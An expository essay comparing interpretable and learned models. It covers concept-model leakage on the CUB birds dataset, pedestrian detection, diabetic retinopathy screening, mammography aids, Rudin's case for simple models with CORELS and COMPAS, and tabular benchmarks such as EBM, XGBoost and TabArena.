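Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the answer that its name does not express. Suppose a model scores "curved beak" at 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. A person reads both as "yes", but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives a formal definition in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. If I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reveals about B, then a concept leaks when

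I(its score; the class) > I(its true label; the class)

A score can also contain too much information about other concepts, for instance if the score for "red wing" contains information about the beak. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) propose measures of both kinds of leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*.

The standard test for concept models is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concepts that people had marked for each photograph, without the photographs. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time. Widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70%, so they seem to use information that the concepts do not contain.

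Noisy annotations could also explain part of this difference. Only one paid worker annotated each photograph, and some workers marked features of the body or tail when only the head was visible. Yes-or-no answers also lose detail, such as how curved a beak is. A model that detected the concepts more accurately than the workers did could legitimately score above 37.5%, so Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as a rough reference, not an upper limit.

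The usual training labels have a different fault. Developers replace each photograph's annotations with the majority vote across its species, so every photograph of a species gets the same concept labels, even if the bird's wing is hidden. These labels agree with the original annotations only 82% of the time. A model can score 100% on them by recognising the species first and then looking up its concepts, whereas a bottleneck is supposed to identify the concepts first and use them to predict the species.

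Saralajew and colleagues tested how much the concept scores depend on such shortcuts by limiting how much of the photograph went into each score. They compared a ResNet-50 with BagNets of different patch sizes, then trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the concept scores alone.

| What each concept score can use | Accuracy on concepts | Accuracy on species |
| --- | --- | --- |
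| The whole photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| One patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| One patch of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| One patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Limiting the scores to the largest patches doubled the errors on species and brought accuracy close to what the annotations support. The simplest explanation is that much of the original accuracy came from cues elsewhere in the photograph. But a small patch can also leave out real evidence, such as the shape of a wing, and BagNets differ from ResNet-50 in more than patch size. Some of the 29-point drop therefore occurred because the model was less able to detect the concepts, not because leakage was removed.

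Another result is hard to attribute to noise because it concerns a single trained model. A concept embedding model trained on the annotations for individual photographs identified 67.5% of species correctly. A classifier given only the probabilities shown to users got 52.2% right, and one given those probabilities rounded to yes or no got 38.8%. Most of the model's advantage over the 37.5% reference therefore came from information that a user would not see or notice.

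A plain concept bottleneck model lost much less, falling from 58.2% to 52.1% after rounding. Its yes-or-no answers still carried more information than the workers' annotations. The answers may have been more accurate than the annotations, or may have reflected the species as a whole.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. In a concept embedding model, this changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average. A user reading the probabilities could not have told why the species changed.

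Local patches did not fully solve this problem either. A BagNet's score for a concept comes from one patch, so the researchers could check its location. With the majority-vote labels, the patch was close to the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head as evidence for the body, wings and tail, because the head is the best clue to the species. Training on the annotations for individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46%.

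### Is some leakage useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because developers rarely know every useful concept in advance and labelling more of them is expensive. If a list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles.

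He demonstrates this with a version of CUB that keeps only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model that used only those concepts scored 47.6%. A second model combined the 22 concept scores with 500 unnamed features and scored 73.3%, so the first model made about twice as many errors. A longer concept list would close part of that gap.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and the information about each named concept stays in a known place, so that a user can correct it. To encourage this, he trains the model to give the right label after someone has set all the concepts to their true values. The unnamed features then learn to supply what is missing, and correcting a concept still improves the label.

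He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models and found that, on average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, so the leaky model appears to use the named concepts in much the same way as a strict one. Without the special training, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage need not stop users from correcting a model, but weaker evidence that the model remains legible. The two designs differ mainly in the 500 unnamed features, so those features presumably account for most of the 26 points of extra accuracy. Each may have a small weight, but together they can decide the label, and comparing the five largest weights would not reveal this.

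Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. A user can still work out the strict model's label from its 22 concept scores and rule out any influence that does not pass through them, although the scores themselves come from a network that nobody can read. With the leaky model, a user can confirm that "curved beak" counted towards the label but cannot rule out that something unnamed counted for more.

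How much this matters depends on what the legibility is for. A bird expert working with a model may only need to correct its mistakes, and would reasonably choose the one that scores 73.3%. A safety inspector needs to know that no hidden shortcut affects the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga leaves shortcuts aside because they affect all neural networks, not only concept models. But finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to want a legible system, and a tag in the corner of a horse photograph could easily influence one of the 500 unnamed features.

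## How large is the gap when a missed detection can injure or kill?

For about three years after AlexNet won on ImageNet, hand-engineered detectors found pedestrians as well as learned networks did. By 2018, the best hand-engineered detector missed about three times as many people as the networks did. In a system that screens photographs of the eye, replacing hand-designed steps with networks cut false alarms by two-thirds and left missed cases unchanged. That system still looks for lesions that doctors can name, and its performance has stayed fairly close to that of networks without this step. The main mammogram studies compare radiologists with and without a computer's help, so they can't directly measure the gap between two algorithms.

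### Counting missed pedestrians

A pedestrian detector scores each box it draws around a possible pedestrian, and an engineer sets the minimum score for reporting a person. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer people but mistakes more lamp posts for people, so a miss rate means little without the number of false alarms. In a test of 1,000 photographs containing 500 pedestrians, a detector with a strict threshold might miss 150 people and raise 10 false alarms, a miss rate of 30% at 0.01 false alarms per image. With a loose threshold, the same detector might miss only 50 people but raise 1,000 false alarms, a miss rate of 10% at one false alarm per image.

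The usual score averages the miss rate at points from 0.01 to 1 false alarms per image. The points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.01 to 0.1 counts as much as the range from 0.1 to 1. Researchers used to count false alarms per window instead, and a detector examines a huge number of overlapping windows in each image. Omran, Hosang and colleagues (2014) note in *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* that some early detectors turned out to be worse than they had seemed once the field switched to counting per image in 2009.

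The best-known test, Caltech, uses video from a car driving through Los Angeles and has 4,024 test frames. Its standard setting counts only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The miss rates below use this setting unless otherwise stated.

### Level with networks until 2015

Omran and colleagues compared more than 40 detectors on Caltech's pedestrian video. The Viola-Jones detector, which was first applied to pedestrians in 2003 and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, missed 95% of pedestrians. A 2009 detector that added colour to edge counts like those used by HOG, a 2005 detector, missed 56.3%. A later one that searched through many sizes of square for the counts missed 50.2%. These three had trained on INRIA, an older and smaller set of photographs. Training the last one on Caltech video cut its miss rate to 34.8%. Better features therefore lowered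 the miss rate by about 45 percentage points, and better-matched data lowered it by another 15.

A person can read this detector, SquaresChnFtrs, in small pieces. It turns the photograph into ten maps: six for edges in different directions, one for the overall strength of edges and three for colour. Training then builds 2,048 small decision trees, each with three tests, such as whether the near-vertical edges in one square add up to more than a certain amount. An engineer can understand any single test, but there are 6,144 of them, and the final score combines the results from all the trees.

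In July 2014, almost two years after AlexNet's win, Omran and colleagues reported miss rates of around 37% for the leading decision-tree detectors, deformable part models and neural networks alike. They saw no clear evidence that networks were good at learning features for pedestrians. But these networks were a weak test of learning, because most started from hand-designed edge and colour features and none had been pretrained on ImageNet. One network that did learn from raw pixels had been trained on the INRIA dataset and did poorly on Caltech.

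Omran and colleagues then improved the hand-designed approach by adding more filters to SquaresChnFtrs, along with the motion between video frames and the tendency of people to walk in pairs. Each addition alone lowered the miss rate by 3.5 to 5.4 points, and together they lowered it from 34.8% to 22.5%, the best published result on Caltech at the time.

A hand-designed detector still held the record a year later. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) names Checkerboards as the best method published by mid-2015, with a miss rate of 18.5%. Checkerboards runs 61 small filters over each of the ten maps. Zhang and colleagues found the purpose of some of these filters unclear, and built a version with nine simpler filters per map. Its miss rate was 19.2%, which is 0.7 points higher, an error ratio of 1.04. They simplified the filters mainly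 for speed, and the decision trees that used them were no easier to follow than before.

They also tested what networks could add to a hand-designed detector. The detector proposed boxes, and a network trained on ImageNet and then on Caltech gave each box a new score. The table shows the miss rates, measured against a corrected set of labels.

| Detector that proposed the boxes | On its own | Rescored by AlexNet | Rescored by VGG | VGG, with box positions adjusted |
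| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine-filter version, trained on better labels | 12.9% | 17.2% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Checkerboards | 16.1% | 21.0% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| SquaresChnFtrs | 31.5% | 21.2% | 15.9% | 14.7% |
| ACF, a simpler relative of Checkerboards | 48.0% | 28.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |

AlexNet helped the weak detectors a lot but made the two strongest ones worse. The same design had beaten every hand-engineered pipeline on ImageNet by about ten points. VGG, a deeper network from 2014, improved on Checkerboards by less than a point until the researchers added a step that adjusted the boxes and merged duplicates.

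Zhang and colleagues think pooling, which merges neighbouring results inside a network, caused the trouble. Pooling hardly matters for naming the main object in a photograph, but a pedestrian may be only 50 pixels tall. After pooling, a box slightly to one side of the person scored nearly as high as the correct box, and each extra box counts as a false alarm. The hand-designed detectors' scores dropped sharply away from the person.

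Scarce data probably mattered too. Caltech's standard training set has 4,250 frames with about 1,600 views of pedestrians, while ImageNet has 1.2 million labelled photographs. Fixed wavelet filters did better than learned ones when there were few training photographs, so an early advantage for hand-designed features on a small dataset is unsurprising.

Errors in the labels held back every method. Caltech's annotators had marked people in some frames and let software fill in the frames between, but people bob up and down as they walk, so many boxes sat too high or too low. In 2016, training on better labels lowered the nine-filter detector's miss rate from 17.2% to 13.0%. Adding VGG and the box adjustment then lowered it to 10.0%, a smaller improvement than the better labels gave.

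### How far ahead did the networks get?

Deep networks overtook hand-designed detectors in late 2015. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) attributes a large drop in Caltech miss rates to two networks published that year, DeepParts and CompACT-Deep. *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reports that its network, AR-Ped, had a miss rate of 6.5% on the original labels and 4.4% on the corrected ones. The 2020 figures come from *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020). The last column divides the best hand-designed detector's miss rate, 13.0%, by each of the others.

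| Detector | Year | Miss rate, corrected labels | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine hand-designed filters per map | 2016 | 13.0% | – |
| The same, with VGG and adjusted boxes | 2016 | 10.0% | 1.3 |
| AR-Ped | 2018 | 4.4% | 3.0 |
| BGCNet, trained on Caltech | 2020 | 4.1% | 3.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN, trained on larger datasets | 2020 | 2.5% | 5.2 |
| People | – | 0.9% | 15 |

The gap widened between 2016 and 2020 by both measures, and the difference grew from 3.0 to 10.5 points. As on ImageNet, some of this growth reflects where researchers put their effort, because the hand-designed detector in the table does not change after 2016. Some also reflects training data, since Cascade R-CNN missed 6.2% when it trained on Caltech alone and reached 2.5% only after training on two larger collections of photographs. The ratio of 3.2 for BGCNet is a better estimate of how much hand-designed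 features raise the miss rate, although networks like it usually start from ImageNet training as well.

It is hard to say how much a hand-designed detector would have gained from the larger collections. In Omran and colleagues' tests, SquaresChnFtrs did worse on Caltech when its training photographs came from elsewhere. It missed 61.2% after training on KITTI, another driving dataset, and 50.2% after training on INRIA, compared with 34.8% after training on Caltech's own video. Those tests swapped one dataset for another, so they do not show how the detector would have performed with a much larger and more varied collection. It was far from perfect even on its training photographs, which suggests that much of its error came from its features and trees rather than from a shortage of examples.

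The human score comes from experts who marked pedestrians in single frames, shown in random order to keep them from using motion. The corrected labels reuse some of the experts' boxes, which may slightly overstate their accuracy. Even so, the experts were clearly better. In 2015, the leading detectors made about ten times as many errors as the experts when set to catch 95% of pedestrians. By 2020, the best network's average miss rate was still about three times the experts' rate.

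Out of 1,000 clearly visible pedestrians, the hand-designed detector would miss about 130, AR-Ped 44 and a person 9. These are misses in a single frame, averaged over the range of false alarm rates. A car's camera records many frames a second, so a detector gets more chances to spot the same pedestrian before a collision. But those chances are not independent, because someone half hidden behind a van in one frame is usually still half hidden in the next.

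The standard setting also leaves out the people who are hardest to see. The Cascade R-CNN that missed 2.5% of clearly visible pedestrians missed 31.0% of those with 20% to 65% of the body visible. *Too Far to See?* (2017) reports a network that missed 1.9% of people at least 80 pixels tall but 41.9% of distant ones, who make up most of the pedestrians in the Caltech dataset. The best earlier networks missed about 60% of the distant ones.

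Zhang and colleagues found that blur and low contrast had little effect on how well the Checkerboards detector found people. Distant people were hard to detect mainly because they covered too few pixels. In 2015, hand-designed detectors led the rankings in all but a few situations, and in those few every method did badly. A score near the human level on clearly visible people is therefore weak evidence of how well a car will detect a child stepping out from between parked cars, whichever kind of detector it uses.

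### Eye screening with named lesions

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some of their sight to it every year, and early treatment can prevent much of the loss. Screening programmes photograph the retina and refer patients with signs of disease to a specialist. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the screening flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the screening clears.

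The Iowa Detection Program was a hand-engineered system for reading these photographs. Its successor, IDx-DR, relies mostly on neural networks. *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset* (Abràmoff and Lou, 2016) compared the two on Messidor-2, a set of photographs of 874 patients, using the same three specialists' judgments of who was ill. The paper describes the systems as essentially identical apart from the networks, so this is one of the closest comparisons available between a hand-engineered medical system and a learned one. Several of the researchers belonged to IDx, the company that developed the new system.

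Both systems had a sensitivity of about 97%. Specificity rose from 59% with the old system to 87% with the new one, so the share of healthy patients with a false alarm fell from 41% to 13%, an error ratio of 3.1. The new system missed 6 patients, none of whom had severe disease. Because the sensitivities match, nearly all the capability lost to hand-engineering was in unnecessary referrals. Raising the old system's threshold would have reduced those referrals but caused it to miss more patients.

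The earlier software relied on rules for picking out shapes and on wavelets, which the scattering transform also uses. The same paper mentions that learning the wavelets from data improved the results only marginally. That fits the ImageNet experiments, where learning the earliest filters also added little. Accuracy rose sharply only when neural networks replaced whole detectors.

IDx-DR is still partly legible. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate detector for each kind of lesion that doctors associate with the disease. One detects microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), and others detect bleeding and fatty deposits called exudates. Another trained model combines their outputs into a decision about the patient. Most of the detectors are networks, but the one for microaneurysms still used a bank of features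 in 2018.

The design resembles a concept bottleneck in which the concepts are lesions. A doctor can check whether a spot the system labelled as bleeding is bleeding, but not how the network recognised it. The named lesions also help to explain errors. In the 2018 trial, false alarms were more common among patients under 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that the system mistook a shiny membrane in younger eyes for exudates. A network with no lesion detectors would have provided much less evidence about the cause.

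An end-to-end network diagnoses directly from the photograph. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained one at Google on 128,175 photographs that 54 ophthalmologists had graded. Averaging the predictions of ten such networks gave a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.9% on Messidor-2. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew exactly which features the networks used, and that they might have relied on signs that doctors ignore or have never noticed.

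The false alarm rate was 6.1% for Google's network and 13.0% for IDx-DR, but Google counted photographs, while Abràmoff and Lou counted patients. The twofold difference therefore probably overstates how many false alarms the named lesions added. A healthy patient with two photographed eyes can get a false alarm from either one. If the errors in the two eyes were independent, a rate of 6.1% per photograph would become 1 − 0.939², or 11.8%, per patient. The errors in a patient's two eyes probably overlap, so Google's rate per patient would be between 6.1% and 11.8%.

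The two studies also used different specialists to decide who was ill. Counting by patient could raise Google's sensitivity slightly. Across all possible thresholds, Google's end-to-end network ranked an ill case above a healthy one 99.0% of the time, and IDx-DR did so 98.0% of the time. Google's network was probably better, but the gap between it and IDx-DR was much smaller than the gap between either of them and the hand-engineered system.

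Naming the lesions may reduce performance so little here because doctors largely define the disease by those lesions. Medicine had more than a century to work out which signs of retinopathy matter before anyone built the detectors. The list of concepts for birds, by contrast, leaves out much of what separates one species from another.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

The 2018 trial tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system found 173 of them. Its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), above the required minimum of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, above the required minimum of 82.5%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any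 field of medicine it allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the images.

Sensitivity was about ten percentage points lower than in the laboratory, partly because the trial used a harder standard. The expert graders worked from three-dimensional photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the system's own pictures, so they could find disease that those pictures didn't show. The system caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, and 16 of the 19 in whom a separate scan had found swelling at the centre of the retina.

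The table applies the results to 1,000 people with diabetes, assuming 100 of them need a referral. For Google's network on Messidor-2, the higher number of unnecessary referrals allows for two photographs per person.

| System and test | Patients missed | Unnecessary referrals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa Detection Program, Messidor-2 | 3 | 365 |
| IDx-DR, Messidor-2 | 3 | 117 |
| Google's network, Messidor-2 | 4 | 55 to 106 |
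| IDx-DR, 2018 clinical trial | 13 | 84 |
| Google's network, 2022 study in Thailand | 9 | 41 |

Moving IDx-DR from the laboratory to the clinic added about ten missed patients per 1,000, far more than the difference between any two systems on Messidor-2. Photograph quality and the graders' standard affected the number of missed cases more than legibility did.

The last row uses a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, which *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* gives for Google's system in Thailand. Taken at face value, IDx-DR misses 1.5 times as many cases as Google's system and raises twice as many false alarms. But the patients, cameras and graders all differed, and results for a single product vary by about as much. The same review reports a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% for EyeArt, a commercial rival, in more than 100,000 primary care visits. *Artificial intelligence-driven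 transformations in diabetes care* reports 96% and 88% for EyeArt in a study of 521 patients. A four-point gap between two systems in separate studies is therefore weak evidence that one design is better.

For retinopathy, the gap in false alarms between hand-engineered and learned systems was large by 2016. The gap between the partly legible design and end-to-end networks was small that year, and later studies don't clearly show whether it has changed. The partly legible design is nonetheless in use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR.

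The practical alternative to a screening system is often an ordinary eye examination or none at all. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same grading standard the trial used. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. A few points of sensitivity lost to a readable design would therefore matter much less than whether a clinic has a screening system at all.

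### Mammograms and the radiologist's second opinion

Older computer-aided detection systems for mammograms mark every spot that looks suspicious and leave the decision to a radiologist. They generally rely on features that engineers designed. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the FDA first approved one in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used them for 74% of mammograms in the United States.

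Large studies then found little benefit. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Fenton, Taplin and Carney followed clinics as they adopted the technology. The study covered 222,135 women and 43 facilities (Imaging Technology News, 2007). The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, while biopsies increased. Across all the clinics, radiologists who used the aid rated a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without cancer 87.1% of the time, compared with 91.9% for those who did not use it. The clinics chose whether to buy the system, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

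A later study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015), covered more than 625,000 digital mammograms. Computer-aided detection improved no measure of accuracy across 271 radiologists, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's summary, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). It was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth that has not spread and may never become dangerous.

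The number of marks helps explain these results. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* tested an aid on the earlier mammograms of 120 women, all of which radiologists had cleared at the time. Thirty-one of the women had later received a cancer diagnosis between screenings. The aid marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31, a respectable result for cancers that radiologists had missed, but it also marked 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer. When 19 radiologists read the set with the aid, they recognised 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, and recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. Because marks appear on about four in five healthy women's mammograms, a mark gives a radiologist little reason to change their mind, and acting on every mark would lead to many needless biopsies.

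Older aids could still take over some of the work. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 31,057 women in England, where two people normally read each mammogram. One reader with the aid found virtually the same number of cancers as two readers without it. The trial is better evidence than the American studies in one respect, because it assigned the way each woman's mammogram was read at random.

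The best evidence on newer, learned systems comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read each one, and marked suspicious areas. The comparison group had the usual two readers and no AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less to read with AI, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

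Of every 1,000 cancers found at screening or before the next screening, radiologists would miss about 262 without AI and 195 with it. The benefit looks smaller per woman screened. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, about one fewer for every 4,800, and the difference could be due to chance.

The two ways of counting differ because sensitivity also rises when screening finds additional cancers. Going by the trial's figures, screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it. AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the number that surfaced before the next screening fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for carcinoma in situ, whereas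 the older aids had mainly increased detection of carcinoma in situ.

The older aids and the Swedish AI did different jobs, so the difference between their benefits, roughly zero and 6.7 points, doesn't measure the capability lost to hand-engineering. The older aids added marks to mammograms that a radiologist was going to read anyway, while the Swedish AI also selected which mammograms got a second reader. An older system with fewer false marks might have done some of that sorting too. The American studies compared radiologists with and without the aid in ordinary practice, whereas the Swedish trial compared AI support with a standard of two readers, which is harder to beat. Because the learned system did better against a tougher comparison, it is probably more capable, but we can't know how much more without testing both on the same mammograms.

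## Where do legible systems lose little or nothing?

Legible systems come closest to learned ones when working with tables of meaningful variables, reconstructing scenes from photographs, and planning a car's path through traffic. On many noisy tables, a readable model loses only a point or two. In the other two areas, systems built from human-written rules and equations matched or beat learned ones into the early 2020s. Learned systems have since moved ahead in parts of all three, though the strongest ones for driving and reconstruction still rely on some hand-written steps.

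### Why a simple model may be among the best

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that complex models seldom beat simple ones by much when the columns of a table already mean something, such as age or number of previous arrests. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. But power engineers' comments on a readable model helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

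Rudin also objects to unfair baselines. Researchers often use CART to represent readable models, but this 1984 decision-tree algorithm picks one question at a time without searching for the best whole tree. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) says newer algorithms find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes.

Her explanation for why good simple models exist relies on the Rashomon set, named after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f in some class for which

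error of f ≤ error of the best model + θ

where the errors are on the training data and θ is a small tolerance. If the best model gets 33% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 34%. When this set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes a model that people can read. Semenova and colleagues prove a version of this under the assumption that simple functions can closely approximate the complex ones. For example, a gently wavy curve has a straight line near it, and the line may fit the data almost as well.

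Noise makes the set of good models larger. Two people with identical records may behave differently, and a model that uses only those records can't predict both correctly. A complex model also tends to fit accidents in noisy training data, so its extra flexibility helps less. Noise also makes good models hard to tell apart. If a model is right about 67% of 1,000 people, that score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from chance alone.

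Rudin accepts that object recognition is different. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the label has almost no noise. She also agrees that very complex networks dominate vision and language. Her argument is therefore compatible with the large gap on ImageNet.

A large Rashomon set does not guarantee a readable model. Networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting points reach nearly the same accuracy, yet nobody has found a readable model that matches them. Similar performance across different kinds of algorithms is a better sign. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms first and searching for a readable model if they all perform similarly. ImageNet would have failed this check in 2012, when AlexNet was far ahead of every other pipeline.

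### Three rules against more than 130 questions

Rudin's most famous example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. An algorithm called CORELS produced this model from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
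3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS for the same purpose, and it needs more than 130 pieces of information. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average test accuracy of 66.5% for rule lists from CORELS and 66.0% for COMPAS. Both figures varied by nearly two points between test sets, so the difference means little.

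The short list also leaves fewer chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have 130 entries each, will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

But COMPAS is a weak test of whether legibility reduces accuracy. Experts designed it, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if the company published it. Three rules can match this long, secret questionnaire, but that doesn't show they can match the best learned model. Her other evidence is more relevant. She cites studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well, across many types of crime and definitions of re-arrest. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and she reports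 that the readable and opaque entries performed equally well.

Finding such models takes work. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm includes a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses theorems to rule out most of them in advance, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to produce very small models took significantly longer to train. Building legible models for tabular data can therefore take more computing time and skilled labour.

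### How large are the gaps on tables?

Tables contain little structure that a neural network can use but simpler models can't. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas swapping pixels destroys a photograph. Vision networks gain much of their power from combining neighbouring pixels, and the columns of a table have no meaningful order to use in this way.

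The strongest readable models for tables are usually additive. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns one curve for each column and adds a few terms for pairs of columns:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(previous arrests) + … + g(age, previous arrests)

A reader can plot each curve and see, for instance, that risk falls with age and then levels off. A linear model would force the risk to change by the same amount with each year of age. The usual comparison models are XGBoost and LightGBM, which add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees and are too large to follow.

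In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had the highest average AUC (the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one) across 40 datasets, at 0.919, compared with 0.917 for both LightGBM and XGBoost. Its lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the three models tied, with an average of about 0.908 for the EBM and between 0.908 and 0.909 for the other two.

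Other comparisons show large gaps on some datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared simple readable models with XGBoost on seven datasets, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The table shows the better score of two readable models, logistic regression (a kind of linear classifier) and a decision tree. The last column is the readable model's distance from a perfect score divided by XGBoost's distance.

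| Dataset | Best simple readable model | XGBoost | Difference | Ratio of shortfalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 1.1 |
| Bank customers who leave | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 | 1.1 |
| Income above a threshold | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 | 1.2 |
| Spam email | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.036 | 1.8 |
| Car ratings | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 | 2.6 |
| Forest type | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 | 2.7 |
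| Phases of a gesture | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 | 1.5 |

The pattern mostly supports Rudin. The three smallest gaps are in predicting people's finances and choices, where even XGBoost does only moderately well. The gaps are larger for spam, cars and forests, where the columns nearly determine the answer. Gestures are the exception, because they have the largest gap even though the best score is low. Their 32 columns describe movement, and a single reading of a hand's speed is little help in identifying the gesture. A low score may therefore mean that the columns are hard to use rather than that the outcome is noisy.

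The car ratings come from a small hierarchy of hand-written rules, so a readable model with no errors exists. Neither of the two standard methods found it. The gap on this dataset therefore reflects the search for a readable model, not a limit on what readable models can do, and the same may be true of other such tests.

Elhadri and colleagues also built a network whose internal features are described by short rules, and it scored 0.634 on gestures, almost level with XGBoost. However, its average prediction on gestures used 32 features at once, and the researchers acknowledge that the rules are made after training and are sometimes incomplete. The network recovers accuracy by giving up some legibility, much as concept models do when information leaks through their scores.

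### A harder test for additive models

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding public comparison. It examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificially generated data and tables extracted from images, among others. It gives methods Elo ratings, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on 91% of datasets.

The ratings below come from the autumn 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). For every method except the last, the settings were tuned and several versions were averaged. The last column gives the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if the best method for each dataset replaced it.

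| Method | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Possible reduction in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 34% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 71% | 17% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 98% | 4% |

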